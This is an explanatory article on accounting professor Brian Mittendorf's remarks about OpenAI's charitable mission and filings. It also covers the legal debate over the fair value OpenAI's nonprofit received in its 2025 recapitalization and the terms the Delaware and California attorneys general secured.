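# Brian Mittendorf on OpenAI's Charitable Assets and Attorney General Oversight

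## Who Brian Mittendorf is and what he has said about OpenAI

Brian Mittendorf is a professor of accounting at Ohio State University who studies the finances of charities and often comments on them in the press. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still controls it. Since 2023, lawyers, state officials, nonprofit leaders and one of OpenAI's co-founders have argued over what the company owes the public for the value it built under a tax-exempt mission. Mittendorf's part in that argument is small and concerns what evidence would let an outsider tell whether OpenAI is serving its mission at all.

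Mittendorf holds the H.P. Wolfe Chair in Accounting at Ohio State and teaches courses on the financial statements of nonprofit and governmental organisations, according to his faculty page, Fisher College of Business' *Brian Mittendorf*. He is a certified public accountant who took his doctorate at Ohio State in 2002 and taught at Yale until 2009, according to his curriculum vitae at the Fisher College of Business. A lawyer studying a charity wants to know what duties bind the directors and who can take them to court, while an accountant wants to know what the charity owns, what it is worth, and how much of this anyone can learn from its filings. The accountant's questions are awkward for OpenAI because the charity's main possession is a stake in, and control over, a company whose shares had no public market price when the charity received them.

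### What a charity is

Most large American charities are nonprofit corporations, which have directors but no owners. OpenAI started in this form. *Profit or Purpose?*, a Chicago Booth podcast episode on the company, describes a Delaware non-stock corporation without owners or shareholders, whose board had to ensure that its assets and work served the public. When a business subtracts its debts from its assets, the remainder is called shareholders' equity. A charity calls this remainder "net assets" because no one owns it. These charitable assets, which can include money, property and rights, must go to the charity's stated purpose and never become the property of its directors or investors.

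A charity that qualifies under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code pays no income tax on its charitable work, and its donors can usually deduct their gifts. Beaty (2024) explains in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* that these tax benefits are given on the condition that donated money and assets stay within the charitable sector.

Because a charity has no owners, nobody has a shareholder's financial motive to watch its managers. Open Casebook's *Non-Profit Corporations, Charities, and Foundations* notes that the state attorney general is often the only authority responsible for overseeing a charity. Outsiders have to rely largely on the Form 990, a return that most charities must file each year with the federal tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and show to anyone who asks. It lists income, spending, assets, grants and executive pay,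 and briefly describes the charity's mission and work.

### OpenAI's structure, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 to fund the research, development and distribution of artificial intelligence for the public benefit. By 2019 the board had decided that gifts and grants would not pay for this, and set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors in the subsidiary could receive up to 100 times their stake. Any profit above that cap would go to the nonprofit (Transformer, *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*). OpenAI warned investors to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", as quoted in *Legal Complications Await If OpenAI Tries To Shake Off Control* by law professors Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui (2024).

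The arrangement came under strain in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Aspan (2023) saw the dismissal as a rare reversal of the usual balance between purpose and profit. A year later, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI, reportedly on the condition that it become a for-profit company within two years. In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part in May 2025.

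Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, then announced the recapitalization in *Built to benefit everyone* on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Ordinary equity replaced the capped returns. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received a stake of about 26 percent in the new company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the transaction, with conditions.

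### The comment of March 2026

Mittendorf's only known public comment on OpenAI is a remark he emailed in March 2026. He was not responding to any of the events that drew the most attention to the company's structure: the board crisis, the 2024 plan, the recapitalization, the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that spring, or the Foundation's first tax filing after the recapitalization.

On 24 March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation pledged to give away $1 billion over the next year for health research and for softening the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and mental health. The previous October, it had promised $25 billion for similar causes without saying when it would spend the money. Beaty (2026) covered the pledge for the Associated Press in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, went through the nonprofit's old tax filings, and asked Mittendorf about them. He cautioned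 that the forms were poorly suited to showing what OpenAI does or how far its activities serve the charitable mission. He wrote that people tend to look at the financial part: "Is the immense value creation being used to further a charitable objective?" He thought it equally important to ask "whether the product they are developing is serving humanity as they envisioned."

So he separates the test of whether the money goes to charity from the test of whether OpenAI fulfills its mission, which was to build AI that benefits humanity. OpenAI could pass one and fail the other. ChatGPT could earn a fortune and the Foundation could spend its share on curing diseases, while the product itself harms people. The mission would then have failed even though the money went to charity. Or the product could do a great deal of good while private investors take nearly all the proceeds.

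Most of the public dispute has been about the first test, which concerns money. When the Foundation made its first round of grants, $40.5 million in December 2025, the head of the James Irvine Foundation, a Californian grant maker, called it "an embarrassingly small amount of money", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). OpenAI's usual defence is also about money. Taylor argued for the recapitalization on the grounds that the Foundation's stake grows as the company succeeds, which leaves more to give away, but this doesn't address the question about the product.

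The filings support Mittendorf's caution. The nonprofit reported $51 million in expenses in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019, the year the capped-profit subsidiary was created. The drop could mean that the charity had nearly shut down or, just as plausibly, that its work had moved into a company it controlled, and the totals don't show which. OpenAI's return for 2023 lists gross receipts of $5,363,248, which gives no indication that investors would value the whole enterprise at $157 billion in October 2024. For 2024, the nonprofit reported $4,433 in contributions and $7.6 million in grants.

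The New York Times obtained the Foundation's tax return for 2025 and reported on it on 1 December 2026, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with a stake worth about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the country by estimated assets. Its grants for the year came to about $41 million. Almost all of the increase in assets came from the recapitalization, which turned the nonprofit's old rights over the business into equity and rights to shares that it could report at a dollar value. These totals don't measure whether OpenAI's products did more for humanity at the end of the year than at the start.

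The forms do provide some evidence about the mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, read the return for 2024 and noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its description of its purpose, which had earlier referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity". A charity has to describe its mission on the form every year, so the public can see when the wording changes. But the form only shows what OpenAI wrote about itself, and Mittendorf's second test is about what the product does.

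Evidence for that test has to come from elsewhere. Some of it appears in Beaty's article, which mentions lawsuits alleging that chatbots worsened mental health crises, communities worried that data centres will raise their electricity bills, and disputes over the use of AI in war. No accounting standard adds these up or sets them against the benefits, and it is unclear whether a regulator would try. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer for nonprofits whom Beaty interviewed in 2024, said that regulators often defer to a board's business judgment as long as its members have no conflict of interest. If he is right, it is mainly the Foundation's directors who judge whether the product serves humanity. According to the Chronicle, all but one of them also sat on the company's board in January 2026.

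Mittendorf did not say that OpenAI had failed either test. His published remark contains no legal argument, no estimate of what the charity should have received and no opinion of the attorneys general. Beaty, not Mittendorf, linked his question to Musk, who had sued OpenAI for betraying its mission. That May, a judge dismissed Musk's claims because he had filed them too late. The lawyers Beaty interviewed in 2024 went further than Mittendorf. Jill Horwitz of UCLA, one of the three law professors quoted above, told her that when the charitable and commercial sides of such a venture conflict, the charitable purpose must always win.

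### What he has written about other charities

Mittendorf has written a good deal about charities on his blog, Counting on Charity, and in the press. The views below are about other organisations, not OpenAI.

One of them concerns a point of law that matters for the OpenAI Foundation. During the 2016 presidential campaign, critics attacked the Clinton Foundation for giving little of its money away in grants. Mittendorf replied in the Chronicle of Philanthropy that, despite its name, it was "actually a public charity", a line that PolitiFact quoted and ExpertFile reproduces. A private foundation typically gets its money from one donor and makes grants to others, and federal law requires it to pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year. A public charity has no such requirement. The OpenAI Foundation is also a public charity, as the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation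 a Private Foundation?* Five percent of a $130 billion stake would be $6.5 billion a year, compared with the $1 billion the Foundation pledged in March 2026.

He has written most persistently about disclosure. Several of his pieces concern donor-advised funds, accounts at a sponsoring charity that let a donor take the tax deduction at once and recommend grants later, with no federal deadline for paying the money out. In a 2018 article for Philanthropy Daily, he called on the sponsors to release their data so that researchers could see whether the funds change how people give. Philanthropy Daily also published his article on charities that become obsessed with growth, which it summarised as a warning that organisations dedicated to doing good get into trouble when money becomes their top priority. "Beyond Profits", which he wrote with Anil Arya and Ram Ramanan, is the closest of his academic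 papers to OpenAI's situation. It discusses "dual-purpose organizations" and how their rise affects disclosure, and was published in *The Accounting Review* in 2019, the year OpenAI created its capped-profit subsidiary.

Mittendorf's main subject in discussing attorneys general has been the National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun-rights group. In August 2020, Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, sued the NRA and four of its current and former officials. Mittendorf explained the case to general readers in *Why New York is suing the NRA*. The NRA is politically divisive, but Mittendorf wrote that the suit was about whether its internal operations complied with the nonprofit law of New York, the state that had chartered it. A primary goal of the suit was to dissolve the organisation.

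In February 2024, a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, the NRA's former chief executive, had misspent millions of dollars. The second phase of the trial opened that July, almost four years after James filed the case. By then she was asking for an independent monitor over the group's finances and a ban on LaPierre's return, Fortune (2024) reported. An attorney general can take a nonprofit's leaders to trial and win, but it takes years, and the remedy sought at the end may be much milder than the one that first made headlines.

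A parallel suit in Washington is closer to the dispute over OpenAI because it concerned a charity tied to a larger organisation with its own interests. The NRA Foundation is the charitable arm of the NRA. Karl Racine, then attorney general of the District of Columbia, alleged that the foundation had let the NRA drain its funds through multi-million-dollar loans and unjustified fees, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *AG Racine Sues NRA Foundation for Diverting Charitable Funds*. He also accused the foundation of failing to operate independently and of putting the NRA's interests ahead of its own charitable purposes.

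## Whether charitable assets can pass to private owners

A charity may sell its assets, even to a business that its own directors run, if it gets a fair price and keeps the money for charity. Abandoning its purpose is much harder and usually requires a court's permission. Much of the dispute over OpenAI has been about which of these it was trying to do, and how to work out a fair price.

### The argument from OpenAI's articles

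The main premise comes from the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI's founders filed in Delaware in December 2015. In it, they declared the nonprofit's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes and barred its income and assets from ever benefiting a director, officer, member or other private person. A coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders relied on this clause in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to California's attorney general on 9 April 2025.

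Federal tax law also bans private benefit, an advantage to private persons that is more than incidental to the charity's work. Lawyers call it private inurement when the advantage goes to insiders such as directors. A charity can still pay its staff and trade with businesses, because it gets something of equal value in return. So an asset may leave the charity only for fair market value, the price a willing and informed buyer and seller would agree on, and whatever the charity receives replaces the asset as charitable property. If the whole charity turns into a business, the business generally pays that price to another charity (Fortune, 2024).

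OpenAI has not disputed that its nonprofit must receive fair value. In the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers maintained that the nonprofit had received it. They left open whether early donations such as Musk's had created a charitable trust that a court could enforce, a question then in litigation.

### What counts as a fair price

A Delaware case about a family charity shows how a court judges the price when the directors have an interest in the deal. In 1985 the F.M. Kirby Foundation owned 15 percent of Alleghany, a holding company, and this stake made up 80 percent of the foundation's assets. Tax law required the foundation to sell most of the shares by 1986 or pay a penalty tax. It traded them to Alleghany for American Express shares, at market prices. All four of the foundation's directors owned Alleghany stock, and one of them,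 Fred Kirby, headed both organisations. Delaware's attorney general, Charles Oberly, challenged the swap as unfair to the foundation and lost.

The Supreme Court of Delaware held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that a charity organized as a corporation follows corporate law, which allows fair deals with insiders, rather than trust law, which nearly forbids them. But the people who run such a charity also have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". If every director has an interest in a deal, the directors must prove that both the price and the bargaining were fair. If independent directors approve the deal, the burden of proof falls on the attorney general. Their approval has no legal force if the deal clearly threatens the charity's purpose or assets.

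The court tested the price by asking what the charity could have got elsewhere. The Kirby Foundation had to sell, and any other buyer would have demanded a discount, so the market price was fair. Oberly argued that the charity also deserved part of the $26 million in tax that Alleghany saved through the swap. The court disagreed because the fair price depended on the stock's value "in the Foundation's hands, not in Alleghany's hands".

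OpenAI's investors stood to gain a great deal from the removal of their profit caps, but under *Oberly* a charity has no automatic claim to a share of the buyer's gain. Unlike the Kirby Foundation, which faced a deadline, however, OpenAI's nonprofit had no legal duty to sell anything. It also controlled the company whose terms the investors wanted to change, so it could have held out for a share. The court also noted that a controlling block of shares sells at a premium. OpenAI's nonprofit had full control, unlike the Kirby Foundation, whose block had no such special value.

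### When a charity may change its purpose

The Kirby swap did not change the charity's purpose, which was to hold investments and give away the profits. One company's shares could serve that purpose as well as another's. The purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit, as stated in its certificate since 2020, is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Controlling a company that is trying to build AGI serves the nonprofit's purpose directly, and it is hard to see what the nonprofit could buy that would serve it as well.

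Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025) made this point in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter from former OpenAI employees, law professors and others. They asked readers to imagine a nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes. In their view no price could make up for the loss of control, so a fair valuation would not make the sale lawful.

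A charity that wants to put its existing assets to a new purpose needs a court to apply cy pres. The court first decides whether the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the court may redirect the assets to a purpose as close as possible to the old one. The attorney general takes part in the case.

Rose Chan Loui, who directs the centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, and Jill Horwitz applied this test to the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have given up control and turned to charitable work in health care, education and science. They argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) that the plan would probably fail. Ensuring that AGI benefits humanity is neither unlawful nor impossible. A purpose is wasteful when the charity has more money than it needs,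 and OpenAI said it had too little. The remaining ground was impracticability, which courts rarely find. Even if a court did find it, grants for health care and education have little to do with AGI.

OpenAI's argument for impracticability was that investors would not provide enough capital while the nonprofit was in control. Chan Loui answered that the nonprofit's purpose is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, which a slower and more careful OpenAI could still do without being the first to build it. By her account, the company also argued that it was changing only its activities, since the nonprofit would still use its share of the profits to help humanity. She thought this plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for one whose main activity is to oversee the development of AGI.

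Her case against the 2024 plan is strong, but it is much weaker against the recapitalization, in which the nonprofit kept its control and its mission.

The petitioners also objected to a change OpenAI made in 2020, when it replaced a promise to "seek to open source technology" (publish it for anyone to use) with one only to "distribute" it. They argued that donations made before then, and the research they paid for, still had to serve the original purpose. They cited *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a 1977 case in which a California appeals court ruled that a hospital corporation could not spend its assets on medical clinics, however desirable the clinics were. OpenAI did not answer this point in its reply, but it would have some basis for defending the change because the original promise applied only "when applicable".

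### The Blue Cross precedent

The petitioners took as their model the conversions of nonprofit health insurers and hospitals in the 1990s. When Blue Cross of California became a for-profit company, about $3.2 billion went to independent foundations. One of these, the California Endowment, was among the organisations whose leaders signed the petition against OpenAI. OpenAI had meanwhile appointed Robert Ross, a former chief executive of the same foundation, to a commission advising its nonprofit.

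The Blue Cross case is evidence that regulators can make a converting nonprofit pay billions of dollars to charities it doesn't control. Blue Cross became an ordinary business, and its charitable value moved to separate foundations. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, still controls OpenAI Group, has nearly the same directors as the company, and holds most of its wealth in the company's shares.

OpenAI argued that the comparison failed because it was not converting its nonprofit. It added that the earlier actions relied on a California statute about nonprofits that run health facilities, and there is no equivalent for AI companies. This is a good argument that the state didn't have to follow the same procedure, but it doesn't remove the duty to obtain fair value, which applies to charities in general.

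OpenAI was also harder to value than a health insurer, whose profits can be estimated from its premiums and claims. In 2024 OpenAI lost about $5 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion, so its value depended almost entirely on forecasts.

### What the nonprofit's rights were worth

With the company valued at $500 billion, the nonprofit's 26 percent stake was worth $130 billion. Gary Mendoza, who oversaw the Blue Cross conversion as California's commissioner of corporations, put the nonprofit's minimum share at 50 percent, or $250 billion. The $120 billion difference is more than 37 times what the foundations received from Blue Cross.

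| Estimate | Value of the whole company | Nonprofit's part |
|---|---|---|
| Stake reportedly planned in late 2024 | $157 billion | $37.5 billion (24%) |
| Half of all future profits, late 2024 | $157 billion | $78.5 billion (50%) |
| Musk's bid, February 2025 | about $300 billion, as reported | $97.4 billion (32%) |
| Stake received, October 2025 | $500 billion | $130 billion (26%) |
| Mendoza's minimum | $500 billion | $250 billion (50%) |

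The $78.5 billion figure comes from a tax return. OpenAI had stated that its nonprofit had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them, and Chan Loui told Transformer that this probably meant the nonprofit was entitled to at most half of the company's future profits. Mendoza's minimum therefore equals the largest share the nonprofit could have claimed from profits alone. If its true share of profits was below half, his figure needs another basis, most obviously the nonprofit's control of the company.

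Karen Blackistone, general counsel at an investment firm, told Transformer that a buyer had no legal duty to pay separately for control, but Chan Loui and Horwitz believed the nonprofit had to be compensated for everything of value it lost. Investors plainly cared about control, since OpenAI would have to repay their $6.6 billion with 9 percent interest if it missed their two-year deadline for restructuring.

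When OpenAI decided to leave the nonprofit in control, it no longer needed to put a full price on that control. But the nonprofit's new control may be worth less to the mission than its old control was. OpenAI had told its earlier investors that the mission took precedence over profit and that the company might never make a profit. A public benefit corporation must, by default, balance its mission against profit.

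The right to profits above the investors' caps is even harder to price. According to the petition, Microsoft was to receive 75 percent of profits until it recovered its $13 billion, and then 49 percent up to a cap of apparently $92 billion. The nonprofit would receive 2 percent during that second stage. It would therefore have received rather little from an ordinary commercial success, but almost all the profits beyond the caps if the company was extraordinarily successful.

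The value of the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps depended heavily on how likely those profits were. If, hypothetically, OpenAI had a 1 in 20 chance of one day earning $2 trillion above the caps, the right was worth about $100 billion, before any discount for the wait. If the chance was 1 in 2,000, it was worth $1 billion. Transformer reported that valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. OpenAI's own forecast pointed to the high end. When it introduced the caps in 2019, it wrote that, if successful, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees.

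In the recapitalization, the nonprofit exchanged this right for its shares and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Through the warrant, the nonprofit keeps some of its old claim to the gains from an extraordinary success, but it would receive them as shares in a company whose other owners no longer have a cap on their returns.

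In 2019, the nonprofit moved technology into its subsidiary. The petitioners listed what it had built by then, including GPT-2, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit had received a capped equity stake in exchange, at a value set by an independent appraisal, and had kept its claim to the residual profits. An appraisal is the right procedure, but OpenAI's reply did not give the appraised value. The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI reported the transfer to the state, which the petitioners wrote was required by California law. OpenAI wrote that it had, and cited a registration form dated November 2020, some 20 months after it announced the new structure.

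Musk's bid seemed to avoid these difficulties because it was an actual offer. In February 2025, he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and Altman immediately rejected the offer. According to 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, a podcast interview with Chan Loui, the bid gave the board a hard choice because the board's legal duty was to the mission. The petitioners treated the offer as a minimum price. OpenAI called it a sham by a competitor who wanted to disrupt OpenAI's fundraising.

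Under *Oberly*, a serious offer would be good evidence of a fair price, because the court compares a deal with its alternatives. But a charity that isn't selling control doesn't need to match an offer for control. The nonprofit kept control and ended up with shares worth more than Musk's bid, although investors had raised their valuation of the company substantially since the bid.

### From $14.7 million to $167 billion

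The nonprofit's tax filings do little to show whether it got a fair price. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists year-end total assets of $14,665,036. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the filings from 2016 onwards, gives the same figure and shows that the highest total for 2016 to 2024 was $31.0 million, in 2019. When Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, the Foundation already held a stake worth about $130 billion.

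OpenAI wrote in the return that the nonprofit "holds an interest" in its operating companies. On the same form, it answered "no" when asked whether the nonprofit's unlisted securities, programme-related investments or other assets came to 5 percent of the total, or about $733,000. If the nonprofit recorded the interest on any of those lines, it did so at less than that amount. Yet in its reply to the petition, OpenAI described its equity interests as the nonprofit's principal charitable assets.

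The likely explanation is ordinary accounting. American accounting rules generally treat research spending as an expense, so technology that an organisation develops itself hardly appears among its assets. If the organisation moves that technology to a company it controls, it usually records the stake it gets in return at the technology's old book value, regardless of market value. The nonprofit's rights could therefore have been worth many billions of dollars while barely appearing on its balance sheet.

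The $167 billion that the Foundation reported for the end of 2025 consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. If its stake was still about 26 percent, the equity figure implies a company worth roughly $540 billion. The returns don't show whether the charity gained or lost in the exchange, because the old rights were recorded at almost nothing and the new ones at roughly market value. OpenAI also stated in the 2024 return that the nonprofit had no independently audited accounts for that year, either of its own or as part of a group.

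### The petition and OpenAI's reply

The petitioners' best argument is about whether the nonprofit's control was real. The San Francisco Foundation and its allies said the 2019 transfer was technically lawful only because the nonprofit's board controlled the company that received the assets. They blamed Altman's return in November 2023 on pressure from Microsoft and the staff, who had large financial interests in the company. If the board could not remove the chief executive, the condition that made the transfer lawful no longer held.

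They added that courts in tax cases look past formal control to see who benefits. In a 1979 case, the Tax Court found that a nonprofit had become a means of subsidising for-profit companies. They asked the attorney general to sue, have the assets valued, with control included, at no less than Musk's bid, and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI.

OpenAI's best answer was that the petitioners were attacking a plan it had since dropped. Under the new plan, the nonprofit would appoint the company's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. No one had shown that the nonprofit's equity interests had gone to private owners. The precedents in the petition concerned fraudulent telemarketers and charities accused of improperly giving property to their own members. Virtually all of OpenAI's employees had supported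 Altman in November 2023, and OpenAI saw no evidence that they did so for money.

OpenAI also argued that gains for investors and employees were not forbidden private benefit, because it needed capital and talent to pursue its mission. It compared itself to the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the for-profit company behind the Firefox browser. But the foundation owns that company outright and shares no profits with outside shareholders, which weakens the comparison.

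OpenAI had the stronger argument on conversion once it had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, but that did not settle whether the price was fair. OpenAI wrote in the same reply that the nonprofit would exchange its existing economic interests, including everything above the caps, for shares in the new company. Removing the caps would benefit investors, so the nonprofit was due fair value for giving them up, whoever controlled the company afterwards. The attorneys general of Delaware and California let the exchange go ahead that October, and no court ruled beforehand on whether a 26 percent stake was enough.

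## What the Delaware and California attorneys general can do, and what they obtained

Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to object to the recapitalization, though neither formally approved it. In exchange, OpenAI made commitments about who would control the company and how it would handle safety. An attorney general who objects to a charity's deal has to fight it in court, as Delaware's did in the Kirby case, and may lose. OpenAI had investors waiting for the restructuring and good reason to avoid a long lawsuit.

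### Why two states have a say

Delaware's attorney general has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because its founders incorporated it there. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's intended beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). If the directors neglect the mission, the attorney general can take them to court on the beneficiaries' behalf. Attorney General Jennings said her task was to ensure that OpenAI's conversion served the public interest and that the price was fair, the NZ Herald reported.

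California can oversee OpenAI because OpenAI operates there. The nonprofit has always had its headquarters in the state, and in 2017 it registered with the attorney general's Registry of Charitable Trusts. California's main charity oversight statute, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, covers charities from other states that do business or hold property in California.

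The statute, which the San Francisco Foundation and its allies quoted in their petition, gives Bonta wide powers of investigation. He may examine a charity's transactions to find out whether it is carrying out its stated purposes. He may order anyone to appear, answer questions under oath, and hand over books, papers and evidence of assets and debts. He can then ask a court to enforce the charity's obligations. Another California law, which the petitioners cited against the 2019 transfer, requires charities to report certain transfers of assets to him. But his office does not rule on federal tax exemption, which it said in April 2025 was a matter for the IRS, as OpenAI pointed out in its reply to the petition.

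The two states also differ on what a charity's directors may do. Under *Oberly*, Delaware courts judge directors largely by corporate law, so a deal approved by independent directors is hard to challenge. California courts treat everything a charitable corporation owns as held in a charitable trust, which the attorney general has a duty to protect. A critic of OpenAI would therefore prefer to argue under California law.

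It is harder to say which state's law applies. Courts usually apply the law of the state where a corporation is incorporated to its internal affairs. The petitioners accepted this for matters such as bylaws and board meetings, but argued that California law governed the assets because OpenAI had built them up there. They cited *Lidow v. Superior Court*, a 2012 California decision that recognises an exception when another state has the closer connection.

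In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers neither conceded nor disputed the point, writing that it was not worth addressing while the company was cooperating with both offices. That October, OpenAI signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), whose preamble lists the nonprofit among the out-of-state charities that Bonta supervises. It leaves the directors' duties to Delaware law. This division is close to the one the petitioners had proposed, though no court has ruled on it.

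### The review, 2024 to 2025

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, first wrote to Bonta about OpenAI in January 2024, two months after the board dismissed and reinstated Altman. When Bonta announced the outcome in October 2025, he said his office had been investigating for a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The investigation would therefore have begun in the spring of 2024, some months before the press reported that OpenAI wanted to remove its business from the nonprofit's control.

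Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, in response to those reports. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction, and coordinated with Bonta's office. By November, OpenAI was in early talks with California, and regulators were likely to look closely at how it valued its intellectual property, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI in Regulator Talks to Become For-Profit Company* (2024).

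On 6 December, one of Bonta's deputies, Christopher Lamerdin, sent OpenAI a letter, which CalMatters later reported. He quoted the clause that irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's assets to its charitable purpose. He asked how OpenAI intended to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, what its restructuring plan was, and what the assets were worth. OpenAI had until 8 January to answer. On 27 December, it published its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Bonta's office would not tell CalMatters whether it had received a reply.

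Jennings disclosed her investigation in a brief to the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Meanwhile, OpenAI's rival Meta urged Bonta in December to stop the conversion, and Musk, another rival, asked him to join the lawsuit. Bonta refused Musk's request in April 2025, writing that Musk had not shown that joining would benefit the public and that Musk appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk's lawyer replied that Bonta had misunderstood the bid.

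In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It told Bonta that its board had decided this after consulting civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general's offices. Jennings later said the change resulted from "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Neither state had sued, so public criticism and the prospect of a lawsuit were apparently enough.

The two attorneys general then broadened their demands from who controlled OpenAI to what its product did. On 5 September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, they wrote to OpenAI's board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, MLex (2025) reported. Any company that sells a chatbot can be sued over a dangerous product, but Jennings and Bonta were also treating the danger as a possible breach of charity law. This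 brought their review close to Mittendorf's second question, whether the product serves humanity.

OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October and signed the memorandum on 27 October. Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the outcome "a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Two weeks is little time to examine a transaction of this size, but both offices had been studying OpenAI's plans for more than a year.

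### The main terms

The Delaware statement and the California memorandum overlap on most points. The memorandum, a signed agreement with 28 numbered paragraphs, is more specific about notice and meetings.

**Control of the company.** The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the business, change its mission or issue other shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation owns only about a quarter of the company, so its control would be weak without these terms. Without the restriction on new voting shares, investors could dilute that control until the Foundation lost it.

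The Foundation can remove directors, but so can two-thirds of the other investors, as the host noted in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the restructuring. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, but investors could keep removing directors they disliked. The memorandum also lets the Foundation's board give up the Class N shares.

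When deciding on safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not balance investors' returns against public benefit as they usually would. This protects the mission where it is most likely to conflict with profit. Directors could delay a dangerous model without being accused of neglecting investors, and could not cite investors' losses as an excuse for releasing it.

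The rule doesn't cover other decisions, so profit counts again when directors decide what to charge or which customers to serve. Whitmer considered this a serious gap, since the mission used to come first in every decision. The rule's reach also depends on what counts as a safety issue. A chatbot that encourages lonely teenagers to talk to it for hours might be classed as a safety problem or just as a successful product. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign behind the open letter of the same name, wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it made that distinction.

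The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can stop the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI Group must sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and see the same information as its directors.

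This keeps a veto over the company's releases inside the charity, where directors owe their duty to the mission. The committee already had the veto before the deal, as the California memorandum refers to powers it had held since September 2024. OpenAI agreed to keep those powers in place after the restructuring and to warn Bonta before materially changing them. In a CalMatters article that LAist republished as *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee, but that much would depend on who its members were and how close they were to OpenAI. At the time, the committee had four part-time members, three of whom were also directors of the company.

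By late October 2026, one year after the recapitalization, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board. The purpose is to have directors who owe nothing to OpenAI Group's shareholders. Two such directors would still be a small minority, and the terms don't require them to know anything about AI safety, apart from whatever Kolter's role demands.

The Foundation must notify California Attorney General Rob Bonta at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction in the Foundation's Class N rights, or moving either organization's headquarters out of California. A notice that omits material facts does not count. Bonta can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance.

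Jennings opened her review in 2024 because of news reports. The notice requirement protects both offices from learning about the next restructuring that way. It gives them time to go to court but doesn't let them veto a restructuring. The memorandum doesn't expressly require notice if the Foundation surrenders its Class N shares, although that would probably count as a change of control.

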